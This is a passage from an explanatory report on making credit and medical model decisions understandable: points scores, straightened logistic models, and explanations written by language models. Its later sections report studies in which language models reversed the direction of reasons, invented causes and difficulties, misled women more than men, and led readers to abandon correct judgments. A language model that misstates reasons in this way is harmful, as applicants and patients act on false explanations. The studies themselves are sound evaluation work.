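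Xuan and colleagues would rather combine explanations that make up for each other's omissions. People who see a counterfactual statement tend to guess which features are most important, so an importance chart next to it would save them from guessing. They didn't test this, and in their own results the importance chart had the lowest score on open statements. Adding it could therefore replace one mistake with another unless the chart also showed the direction of each effect.

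More information can also make an explanation harder to use, as it did in the apartment study when people saw eight coefficients instead of two. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* describes the same trade-off for charts. Some charts show how the contributions add up to the prediction, which an ordinary bar chart doesn't, but this may make them less simple.

Xuan and colleagues also cite two experiments by Bove and colleagues with non-experts. In the 2022 experiment, people rated their own understanding of a list of feature contributions higher when it came with background information. Given what Chromik and colleagues found about such ratings, this is weak evidence that they understood it better. In the 2023 experiment, showing people several counterfactual examples improved both their measured understanding and their satisfaction.

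The second result is more useful here. Someone who reads only that a small boot would have led to a rejection may think the decision depended entirely on the boot. They are much less likely to think so if they also read the sentence from the section on short reasons, which said that the worst value of any one of the sample car's six features would be enough for a rejection.

Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting people try out their own ideas about a system so they can find and correct their mistakes. The admissions study supports this, since people who could change an applicant's features and see the new decision did much better on the quiz than those who only had a list of features. Chromik's participants could do this too and still scored poorly, but their model was more complicated. Most of them (85% of the supervised group and 69% of the online group) thought the whole procedure, including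 the test and the correct answers, had helped them judge their own understanding. They took no second test, so we don't know whether they also understood the model better afterwards.

One kind of explanation probably doesn't suit everybody. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked lay people to rate six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. One style listed all the causes. Others compared the person with somebody else, with her own past or, as counterfactual statements do, with a hypothetical version of herself. Many researchers recommend such comparisons because they resemble everyday explanations. But participants didn't generally prefer them or find them the easiest to understand, and their preferences varied with the person and the situation. The study collected only opinions, so it doesn't show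 which style leads to the fewest false conclusions.

A lender could find that out for its own letters by borrowing the quiz format from Xuan and colleagues. It would give a draft to a few dozen lay people and ask a question that the draft doesn't answer. If the draft said "Your low income counted against you", the lender could ask whether a higher income would have been enough to get the loan, and offer "yes", "no" and "the letter doesn't say" as answers. If most people answered "yes", the lender could add a sentence to prevent that inference.

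## Changing the model so that a simple description is exact

Instead of rewriting a letter until readers stop misunderstanding it, a lender can change the model so that the plain sentence it wanted to write becomes true. It can replace coefficients such as −0.45 with small whole numbers that people can add up by hand, or replace the S-shaped curve with a straight line.

### Adding up points

A *points score* is a linear model with small whole-number coefficients. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS2, which estimates the risk of a stroke. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A table turns the total into a risk, from 1.9% for no points to 18.2% for six.

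A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS2. Ustun and Rudin wrote a program, RiskSLIM, that chooses them from data. With doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, they used it to predict whether intensive-care patients would have a seizure in the next 24 hours. Most of the features are patterns in a continuous recording of the brain's electrical activity:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
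| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Any of three named patterns | 1 |
| A pattern overlaid with fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

A patient with epileptiform discharges and an earlier seizure has two points, so her risk is 27%. If brief rhythmic discharges appear as well, she has four points and a risk of 73%.

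This is still a logistic regression. The risks in the table match log-odds of −3 plus the number of points, so each point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. But people can use the model without knowing that, and the two small tables describe all of it. Some plain sentences about it are also exactly true, such as "The risk is 50% or more if the patient has at least three of these findings, counting brief rhythmic discharges twice."

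Risk still follows the S-shaped curve, though. An earlier seizure adds 15 percentage points to the risk of a patient who would otherwise score one point, and 23 to the risk of a patient who would otherwise score two. But there are so few possible total scores that a reader can look up the risk with and without the earlier seizure.

CHADS2 happens to have a simpler description. Each risk in its table is between 1.43 and 1.48 times the one before, so "Each point makes a stroke nearly one and a half times as likely" is true at every step.

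### Why rounding can go wrong

The obvious way to get a points score is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its coefficients. In the car model, rounding to the nearest whole number changes the intercept from −1.67 to −2. The coefficients for the sample car's four seats and medium safety become 1 each, and those for its other four values become 0. The car's total falls from 0.63 to 0, and its probability of being acceptable falls from 65% to 50%. The high price no longer lowers the car's score, and a big boot scores no better than a medium one.

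Ustun and Rudin tried this on six datasets, allowing at most five features with coefficients from −5 to 5. In data on a bank's marketing calls, every coefficient rounded to zero. The resulting model gave every customer an 11.9% chance of opening an account, which is close to the true average of 11.3% but useless for deciding whom to call.

A common fix is to scale the coefficients up before rounding, so that the largest becomes 5. This keeps small coefficients from rounding to zero, but it also inflates the log-odds. If the largest coefficient was 0.5, every total is now about ten times too big, and the predicted risks move towards 0% or 100%. A cruder method gives every feature a coefficient of 1 or −1.

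The results for 22,530 released prisoners, 59% of whom were arrested again within three years, show what each method does:

| Method | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 0.555 | 7.3% |
| Scaling up, then rounding | 0.692 | 24.2% |
| Coefficients of 1 or −1 | 0.698 | 21.8% |
| RiskSLIM | 0.699 | 2.4% |

*AUC* measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, so tossing a coin would give 0.5. The *calibration error* is the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of people with that score who were arrested again. Two of the rounding methods gave models that were simple to explain and ranked the prisoners almost as well as RiskSLIM did, but their predicted risks were off by more than 20 percentage points on average.

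### Searching for the best whole numbers

An earlier method, SLIM, looks for the whole numbers that produce the fewest wrong classifications. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) describes it. SLIM gives only a yes or a no, so it suits a fixed decision better than a risk estimate. RiskSLIM instead minimises

average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened) + *C* × number of features used

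Ordinary logistic regression minimises the first part when it finds its coefficients by maximum likelihood. The second part is a penalty for each feature, and the person building the score sets its size, *C*. The coefficients must be whole numbers from the start, so they don't need rounding.

The search is difficult because there are so many candidates. For the prisoners, there are over 34 trillion ways to pick five of the 48 features, give each a coefficient between −5 and 5, and choose an intercept between −100 and 100. RiskSLIM splits the candidates into groups and calculates a limit on how well any candidate in each group could do. If that limit is worse than the best score found so far, it discards the group. When no groups are left, the program has proved that no other score does better under the same rules. It completed this proof within 20 minutes for two of the six datasets. For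 the other four, it stopped with a score that might not be quite the best. *FasterRisk* (2022), which presents a quicker method, names scalability as RiskSLIM's major challenge.

The person building the score can add further rules. The doctors didn't want a score in which earlier seizures lowered the risk, so Ustun and Rudin ruled out coefficients whose signs contradicted medical knowledge. Such a rule removes puzzling coefficients like the one for "problems" in the Amazon reviews, and it needn't make the model worse. Ordinary logistic regressions for the seizure data had an AUC of 0.844 without the rule and 0.845 with it.

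### What the seizure score costs

The seizure data came from 5,427 recordings with 87 features. These are the results on recordings that the programs hadn't used for fitting:

| Model | Features | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression of any size | 26 | 0.845 | 2.7% |
| The points score above | 6 | 0.819 | 2.7% |
| A shorter points score | 4 | 0.801 | 2.5% |
| Logistic regression with at most four features | 4 | 0.742 | 4.4% |

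The six-feature score ranks about three more pairs of patients wrongly out of every 100 than the larger logistic regression does, but its probabilities are just as good on average. Whether the extra ranking errors are acceptable depends on what the doctors would otherwise do, since a model with 26 features needs a computer and somebody to enter the data.

A points score is itself a logistic regression, so the best logistic regression with four features must fit the original data at least as well as the best points score with four. Points scores look better in the last row because the 0.742 for ordinary logistic regression comes from a standard shortcut for choosing features, which evidently produced a poor selection here.

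Ustun and Rudin write that decision-makers often find risk scores easy to use and understand, but their experiments measure accuracy and calibration, not whether lay people understand the scores. Lay people may find them easy, because a points score needs none of the decimal arithmetic in Slack and colleagues' worksheet. But a patient's relative could add up the points in a seizure risk score and still not know what an epileptiform discharge is. Small whole numbers can also make risk factors look equal when they aren't. High blood pressure and diabetes count equally in CHADS2, which is true of the score, but a score without half points can't show a small difference between their effects on risk.

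### Newer points scores

Georgantas and Richiardi's *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) builds a score from yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is 60 or older. The program repeatedly adds the question that best corrects the remaining errors, then merges any duplicates. On four classification datasets, the score's AUC ranged from 0.013 below to 0.004 above that of ordinary logistic regression. It used 17 rules on average, compared with 41 for AutoScore, an earlier automatic method.

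Seventeen rules are still a lot for a letter, and the points in their example, a score for the risk of going into hospital with heart failure, have a decimal place. But the example does allow a useful comparison. Smoking adds 1.1 points and moving up two age groups adds 0.9 or 1.3, so one can write, "In this score, smoking counts about as much as being two age groups older." This sentence doesn't mention odds or probabilities, and it holds whatever the person's starting risk.

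Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, choose a score's whole-number points to maximize the *net benefit* of decisions based on it. Net benefit is the credit for people the score rightly flags minus a penalty for those it flags needlessly. Their scores achieved high net benefit on several public datasets and a large credit dataset, with competitive ranking and calibration.

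### Straightening the curve

Points make the weighted sum easier but leave the curve alone. Dervovic and colleagues do the opposite. Their *linearised additive model* keeps the coefficients of an existing logistic regression and replaces the logistic function with a straight line:

predicted risk = 1/2 + weighted sum / (2 × 2.6)

Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. The constant, more precisely 2.5996, minimizes the total squared gap between the line and the curve. Using the line doesn't require refitting the model.

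Dividing a coefficient by 5.2 now gives its effect in percentage points. The coefficient of 1.61 from the example of Alice and Bob becomes 0.31, so one more unit adds 31 points to both their risks. The sentence that was false of the logistic regression is true of the new model, as long as the risk doesn't run into 0% or 100%:

| Risk in the logistic regression | After one more unit | Risk in the straightened model | After one more unit | Increase in the straightened model |
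|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% (Alice) | 35.7% | 7.7% | 38.7% | 31 |
| 25% (Bob) | 62.5% | 28.9% | 59.8% | 31 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 50% | 81% | 31 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 92.3% | 100% | 7.7 |

Dervovic and colleagues give different figures for Alice and Bob, 41% and 56%, because they add the 31 points to the old risks of 10% and 25%. But the old risks come from the logistic regression and the 31 points come from the straightened model, so neither model would output 41% for Alice or 56% for Bob after the change. A lender could easily make the same mistake by updating its explanations before its risk figures.

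The cut-offs also mean that the effects of separate changes don't always add up, although the straight line was supposed to ensure that they did. In the straightened car model, the sample car has a 62% chance of being acceptable. A low price would add 27 points and a low maintenance cost 19. Together they should add 45 (the figures are rounded), but the car can gain only 38 before it reaches 100%. The straightened model would give the improved car a 100% chance of being acceptable, while the original gives it 95%.

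### From unlikely to impossible

The line and the curve are never more than 7 percentage points apart, but the gap is widest at risks of 7% and 93%, near the extremes that matter most to some readers. Every risk below 7% becomes 0%, and every risk above 93% becomes 100%. The woman in Molnar's model with a 5% risk of cervical cancer would hear that she has no risk. Four of the seven risks in the CHADS2 table are also below 7%, so this kind of model seems a poor choice for much of medicine.

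Dervovic and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest two remedies. One is to stop the line slightly short of 0 and 1. This avoids the word "impossible", but everyone beyond the cut-off still gets the same figure. The other is to use a constant larger than 2.6. With a constant of 4, the line would reach zero only when the original risk was below 2%, but it would fit worse in the middle, where a risk of 80% would become 67%.

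They compared straightened and ordinary models on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets. On average, straightening had no measurable effect on the AUC of a plain logistic regression, but on many of these datasets the plain model was close to guessing, so its AUC had little room to fall. Four credit datasets are more informative because the plain model did well on them, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.93. Straightening lowered that by at most 0.003. Models that first sorted each feature into ranges, as a scorecard does, also lost about 0.003.

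We should expect a small loss, because a straight line that always rises keeps people in the same order, except for ties among those at exactly 0% and among those at exactly 100%. In the data from Lending Club, an online loan company, between 81% and 94% of the predictions from the straightened scorecard-like model were exactly 0% or 100%. The original models' predictions were already extreme on these data, probably because the features included payments received after the loan began. On home-equity loans, only 5% of predictions became exactly 0% or 100%.

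The average calibration error rose by about half a percentage point, and the largest error in any range of predictions rose by about three points. These increases are hard to judge because the errors were strangely large to begin with. In one batch of Lending Club loans, the scorecard-like model had a calibration error of 24 points before straightening, even though it ranked borrowers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996.

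### Thirty-six specialists at one bank

To find out whether people could use the straightened model, Dervovic and colleagues sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own employer, JPMorgan Chase. They analysed the answers of 36 who had completed the practice questions and enough of the rest.

Each question showed two small models side by side, a logistic regression and its straightened version, without identifying them. Participants saw the coefficients, a case with two features and both models' outputs for it. They had to say whether each output would rise or fall if one feature changed, and choose whether the change would be about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, or answer "I don't know" for the size.

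In one question, the first feature rose by 3.455. In the straightened model, multiplying this by the feature's coefficient, 0.058, gives the answer, 0.2. In the logistic regression, the coefficient was 0.301, so the log-odds rose by 1.04. Participants then had to put the new total through the logistic function, which raises the output from 0.088 to 0.214, an increase of 0.126, so the best answer was 0.1. The instructions suggested relying on intuition, although calculators were allowed.

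People did better with the straightened model on both tasks. For the direction of the change, the success rate was 3 to 16 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). This gap was bound to be small, since the sign of a coefficient gives the direction in either model. For the size of the change, the success rate was 23 to 50 points higher. Most answers about the straightened model were right, while the most common response for the logistic regression was "I don't know".

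The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference between the models. When asked which was easier to reason about, the largest group said neither, one person chose the logistic regression, and the rest chose the straightened model.

The survey is good evidence that the curve itself causes trouble, because the two models had the same features and differed in little else. If specialists can't judge the size of a change in a logistic regression with two features, lay people are very unlikely to manage it. Lay people might not do well with the straight line either, because the specialists knew what a coefficient was and could multiply 3.455 by 0.058 or estimate the result. Abdul and colleagues' participants made their largest errors when they had to multiply. A lender could spare its customers the multiplication by writing "One more loan application adds 31 points", but the survey didn't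 test sentences like this.

### Which model makes the decision?

A description of a simplified model is true of that model, but it is an unsound explanation of decisions that the original model still makes. Kulesza and colleagues gave such an explanation when they used a single decision tree to stand in for a hundred. If a lender keeps its logistic regression but tells Alice "One more unit adds 31 points to your risk," the statement is false, because her risk would rise by 25.7 points.

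This objection applies mainly to explanations that mention probabilities, which are the ones the straight line was meant to improve. A weighted sum of zero gives 50% on both the line and the curve, so with a threshold of 50%, the straightened model makes exactly the same decisions as the original. Any statement about what would change a decision is therefore true of both models or of neither. For most other thresholds, the lender can keep the decisions the same by moving the threshold. The Austrian employment service's thresholds of 66% and 25%, for example, would become about 63% and 29%. Only thresholds below 7% or above 93% have no equivalent on the line.

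Points scores have no such safeguard, because changing the coefficients can change the decisions. In the rounded car model, the sample car sits exactly on the threshold. *SHAPoint* (2025) starts with a more complex model, which combines many smaller ones, and approximates each feature's contribution with a few levels of points. The points are a sound explanation if a hospital uses them to make its decisions, however roughly they approximate the complex model, but not if the hospital decides with the complex model and gives the patient the points.

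The European and American rules on explanations are also a reason to use the simple model for the decision itself, since both concern the procedure that the lender actually used. A lender that switches to the simpler model can meet these rules with a short explanation, but its customers bear the consequences if that model is less accurate. Some applicants may get a clearer explanation but be refused a loan that the old model would have approved.

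## Explanations written by language models

A lender can keep its logistic regression unchanged and have the explanations written by a *large language model*, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce new text. The lender's software calculates how much each feature contributed to an applicant's score. It sends the language model a table of the features, their values and their contributions, with instructions about length and style, and the language model returns a paragraph.

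The programs that explained the car model filled in fixed templates instead. A person needs to check a template only once, because only the words in the gaps change. A language model writes each text anew, so a lender that sends 10,000 letters would have to check every one.

### From a table to a story

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) called their version of this method XAIstories. They gave GPT-4 a description of the data, a prediction and a table of contributions, and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences. The predictions came from random forests, and the contributions came from SHAP, a method based on Shapley's averaging.

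Most later evaluations also used models made of decision trees. Their results should largely carry over to logistic regression, because the language model receives the same kind of list of positive and negative feature contributions. But a contribution of 0.13 meant 13 percentage points in the forests, while in a logistic regression it would normally mean 0.13 on the log-odds scale, which can change a probability by at most about 3 percentage points. Tests on forests can't measure how often a language model would confuse the two scales.

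Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested a logistic regression with 24 features and 39,239 loans from Lending Club. They gave three language models the features of 500 applicants, already ranked by contribution, and asked them to return the ranking. The models returned all 1,500 rankings without error.

The language models then had to name the four most important features without being given the ranking. They saw the applicant's data and predicted risk, but no coefficients. GPT-4-turbo's lists shared 20% of their features with the correct ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's shared 6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's shared 7%. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give 17%. With two worked examples, the figures rose to 52%, 42% and 18% respectively.

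These scores are a little harsh, because Geng and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value without subtracting a baseline, and another baseline could have produced a different ranking. But the language models named four reasons without having access to the coefficients, so a lender has to calculate the contributions itself and give them to the language model.

### Checking a text against the numbers

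Copying a list is easier than writing prose about it. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, check the prose with a second language model, which reads the finished text and extracts three things about each feature:

- its *rank*, or place in the order of importance
- its *sign*, or whether it raised or lowered the prediction
- its *value*, such as "four seats"

An ordinary program then compares these with the original table. In a trial, the procedure flagged all 60 texts written from scrambled tables and one of 53 correct texts.

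The second language model also extracts *assumptions*, which are reasons that the text gives for a feature's effect and that the table doesn't contain. This text about the sample car is invented:

> The model accepts this car, with a probability of 65%. Compared with an average car, its four seats counted most in its favour, because families need room for their children. Its medium safety rating came next. The high price counted against it, but the big boot nearly made up for that.

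Every value, sign and rank in the explanation is right, but nothing in the model concerns families. The coefficients also don't fit the story about families, because a car with more than four seats has more room for children but scores slightly lower.

Language models often give reasons like this because they are told to. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told theirs to suggest why each feature could have mattered. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) instructs them to give "the underlying cause-effect mechanisms" behind a prediction. In a logistic regression, the only mechanism is multiplication and addition. An added reason can still be useful if it comes from the data, like the remark that reviewers often write that they had no problems, but somebody has to check it against the data.

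That check is hard to automate. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a sentence is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 assumptions to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But it didn't reliably rise for assumptions in texts that language models had written from misleading tables. Even a reliable version would measure only plausibility, so the sentence about families would pass.

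### Mistakes that sound right

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested four language models. Given ordinary tables, each got at least 96% of the signs right, about as many as the researchers did when they wrote the explanations themselves. The researchers then reversed all the signs, so that scoring goals, for example, lowered a football team's chance of having the man of the match. The language models described between 15% and 31% of the reversed signs in their original, sensible direction, depending on the model.

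This is a serious problem when a logistic regression has coefficients with surprising signs, like the one for the word "problems" in the Amazon reviews. Readers can't guess these signs from common sense, so they depend on the explanation, but these are the signs that a language model is most likely to wrongly replace with the expected ones.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) found the same kind of mistake in more recent language models without reversing anything. They took 400 unfavourable random forest predictions about credit, jobs and education, and had five language models explain each prediction from the three largest contributions to it.

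| Language model | Values right | Signs right | Ranks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The more expensive language models did better, so the strongest models now available may make fewer mistakes. But even if 98.6% of reasons have the correct sign, up to 4% of letters with three reasons have at least one wrong sign.

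In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a fact that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the German credit data, for instance, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. An applicant who believed its letter might open an account and thereby lower her score.

When all three of a student's main features pointed towards passing, two of the language models sometimes made up difficulties, such as "challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini also told employees with outside job offers that they had received few.

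The errors affected women more than men. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, and GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding people's sex from the language model wouldn't solve this, because the errors came from the years of experience.

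### Catching the mistakes before anyone reads them

A lender can send a faulty explanation back to the language model to be rewritten. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested this on 100 texts about random forests, 30 of which had at least one wrong rank, sign or value. A checker reported which features had errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the texts. After two rewrites, three texts still had errors.

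When another language model was added to make the texts read more smoothly, between 25 and 28 texts still failed. The advice on style included grouping similar features together, which disrupted the order of importance, and reversing a feature's direction to suit common sense.

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) found a similar conflict between style and accuracy in 2,197 texts by GPT-4o. Every text passed the accuracy check when the model was given a plain instruction and no examples to imitate. Giving it one to five hand-written examples improved the style, but only about 80% of those texts passed.

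The true drop was probably smaller, because the checker was another copy of GPT-4o and also made mistakes. In one table, a mushroom's lack of smell made the prediction of "poisonous" more likely. The explanation reported this correctly, but the checker marked it wrong. Zytek and colleagues suspect the language model was being cautious about poison. Whatever the cause, a checker with the same biases as the writer is least useful when coefficients are surprising.

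The automatic checks cover soundness and some of completeness, but not over-interpretation. A planned grade for texts that were accurate but misleading was dropped because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently.

*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes a compromise between templates and free text. The language model writes the sentences, but it must take every number from a list of contributions and every interpretation from a small set of phrases that a program derives from the fitted model. This rules out interpretations like the one about families who need room. The sentences can still be badly worded. One sample text says that a student's mathematics score lowers a benefit "by -0.0409", which literally means that the score raises it.

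### Do readers understand more?

Martens and colleagues showed stories written by a language model to 66 people without training in data science, who found them convincing 93% of the time. But a convincing story can still contain errors. The paper's example story about a loan describes the applicant as living in "their own house", although the table above it lists the housing as rented.

They also tested comprehension, which few others have done. In a separate survey, 68 lay people answered questions about credit decisions, some with a story and some with a SHAP chart. With a story, 84% picked the best one-sentence summary of the reasons, compared with 34% with a chart. When asked what would happen if two features changed, 65% answered correctly with a story and 49% with a chart. A third question asked which statement matched the explanation. People did six points better with stories on that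 question, but the difference could be due to chance.

This is evidence that lay people can learn something from a generated text. The largest gain calls for some caution because GPT-4 was instructed to end each story with a summary, and people answered the question by choosing a summary. The gain on the what-if question is smaller but more impressive. Both gains are relative to a chart that many lay people find hard to read. A few template sentences might have helped just as much, but the survey didn't include any.

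*ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared charts alone, charts with generic text and charts with text tailored to the reader. By their own rating, lay people found the tailored text the most understandable. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), generated text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. The trust seems to have come from the feeling of understanding, which earlier experiments showed to be a poor guide to what people have understood.

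### Asking follow-up questions

The best argument for language models is that readers can ask them questions. A letter has to be either short or complete, but a conversation can start with one sentence and add detail when asked. A reader told that the sample car passed mainly because of its seats and safety rating could ask, "Would it still pass with two doors?" Software that has the coefficients can correctly answer no. The reader could also ask whether anything else counted, instead of guessing.

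*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model translates the user's question into a short command but doesn't write the explanation. Ordinary code runs the command on the predictive model, and the result appears in fairly fixed wording. A user might ask what would happen if everyone over 30 had a body mass index ten points higher, and learn that the share predicted to have diabetes would rise from 53% to 70%.

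This design keeps invented causes out of the answer, but the translation can go wrong. The best version produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset. Today's language models would presumably do better. When the translation is wrong, the user gets a true answer to a different question, which she may notice because the answer restates the conditions.

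Slack and colleagues tested the system on a model that uses decision trees to predict diabetes risk. They report that people worked more effectively with the system than with a *dashboard*, a page of charts and controls, and 73% of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use it.

A later experiment was less encouraging. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people, most with no background in machine learning, to judge ten loan applications. Participants made a first judgment, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice, and the others could also explore explanations:

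| Form of explanation | Average time | Final agreement with the AI | Kept a correct first judgment when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 minutes | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 86% | 29% |
| Scripted chat with buttons | 52 minutes | 89% | 23% |
| Scripted chat that took up the user's own reasons | 45 minutes | 85% | 26% |
| Free chat with GPT-4 | 62 minutes | 89% | 11% |

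All the explanations made people more likely to abandon a correct judgment, and free chat did so significantly more than the dashboard. No group was as accurate as the AI. He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation improved understanding, but their own test did not support this.

People who chatted with GPT-4 even scored lowest on the objective measure of understanding, which compared the three features they gave as reasons for their decisions with the AI's ranking. This measure is odd because someone could understand the AI perfectly and still prefer other reasons. But these people agreed with the AI 89% of the time, so they seem to have accepted its answers without adopting its reasons.

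A text that also gives the case against a decision may reduce this effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, not of a separate predictive model. When an answer was wrong, the odds that people accepted it were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with one that gave both sides. People still rated the one-sided explanations the most helpful. A list of contributions already contains both sides, so a lender can require the text to include the largest positive and largest negative contributions.

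For a model as small as the car model, a lender could also write and check the sentences in advance and use a language model only to pick the one that answers a customer's question. The answers would then be as sound as a template's, and the customer could ask for as many as she wanted. She might still trust them too much, since even the people who used the scripted chats gave up about three-quarters of their correct judgments when those conflicted with the AI's.
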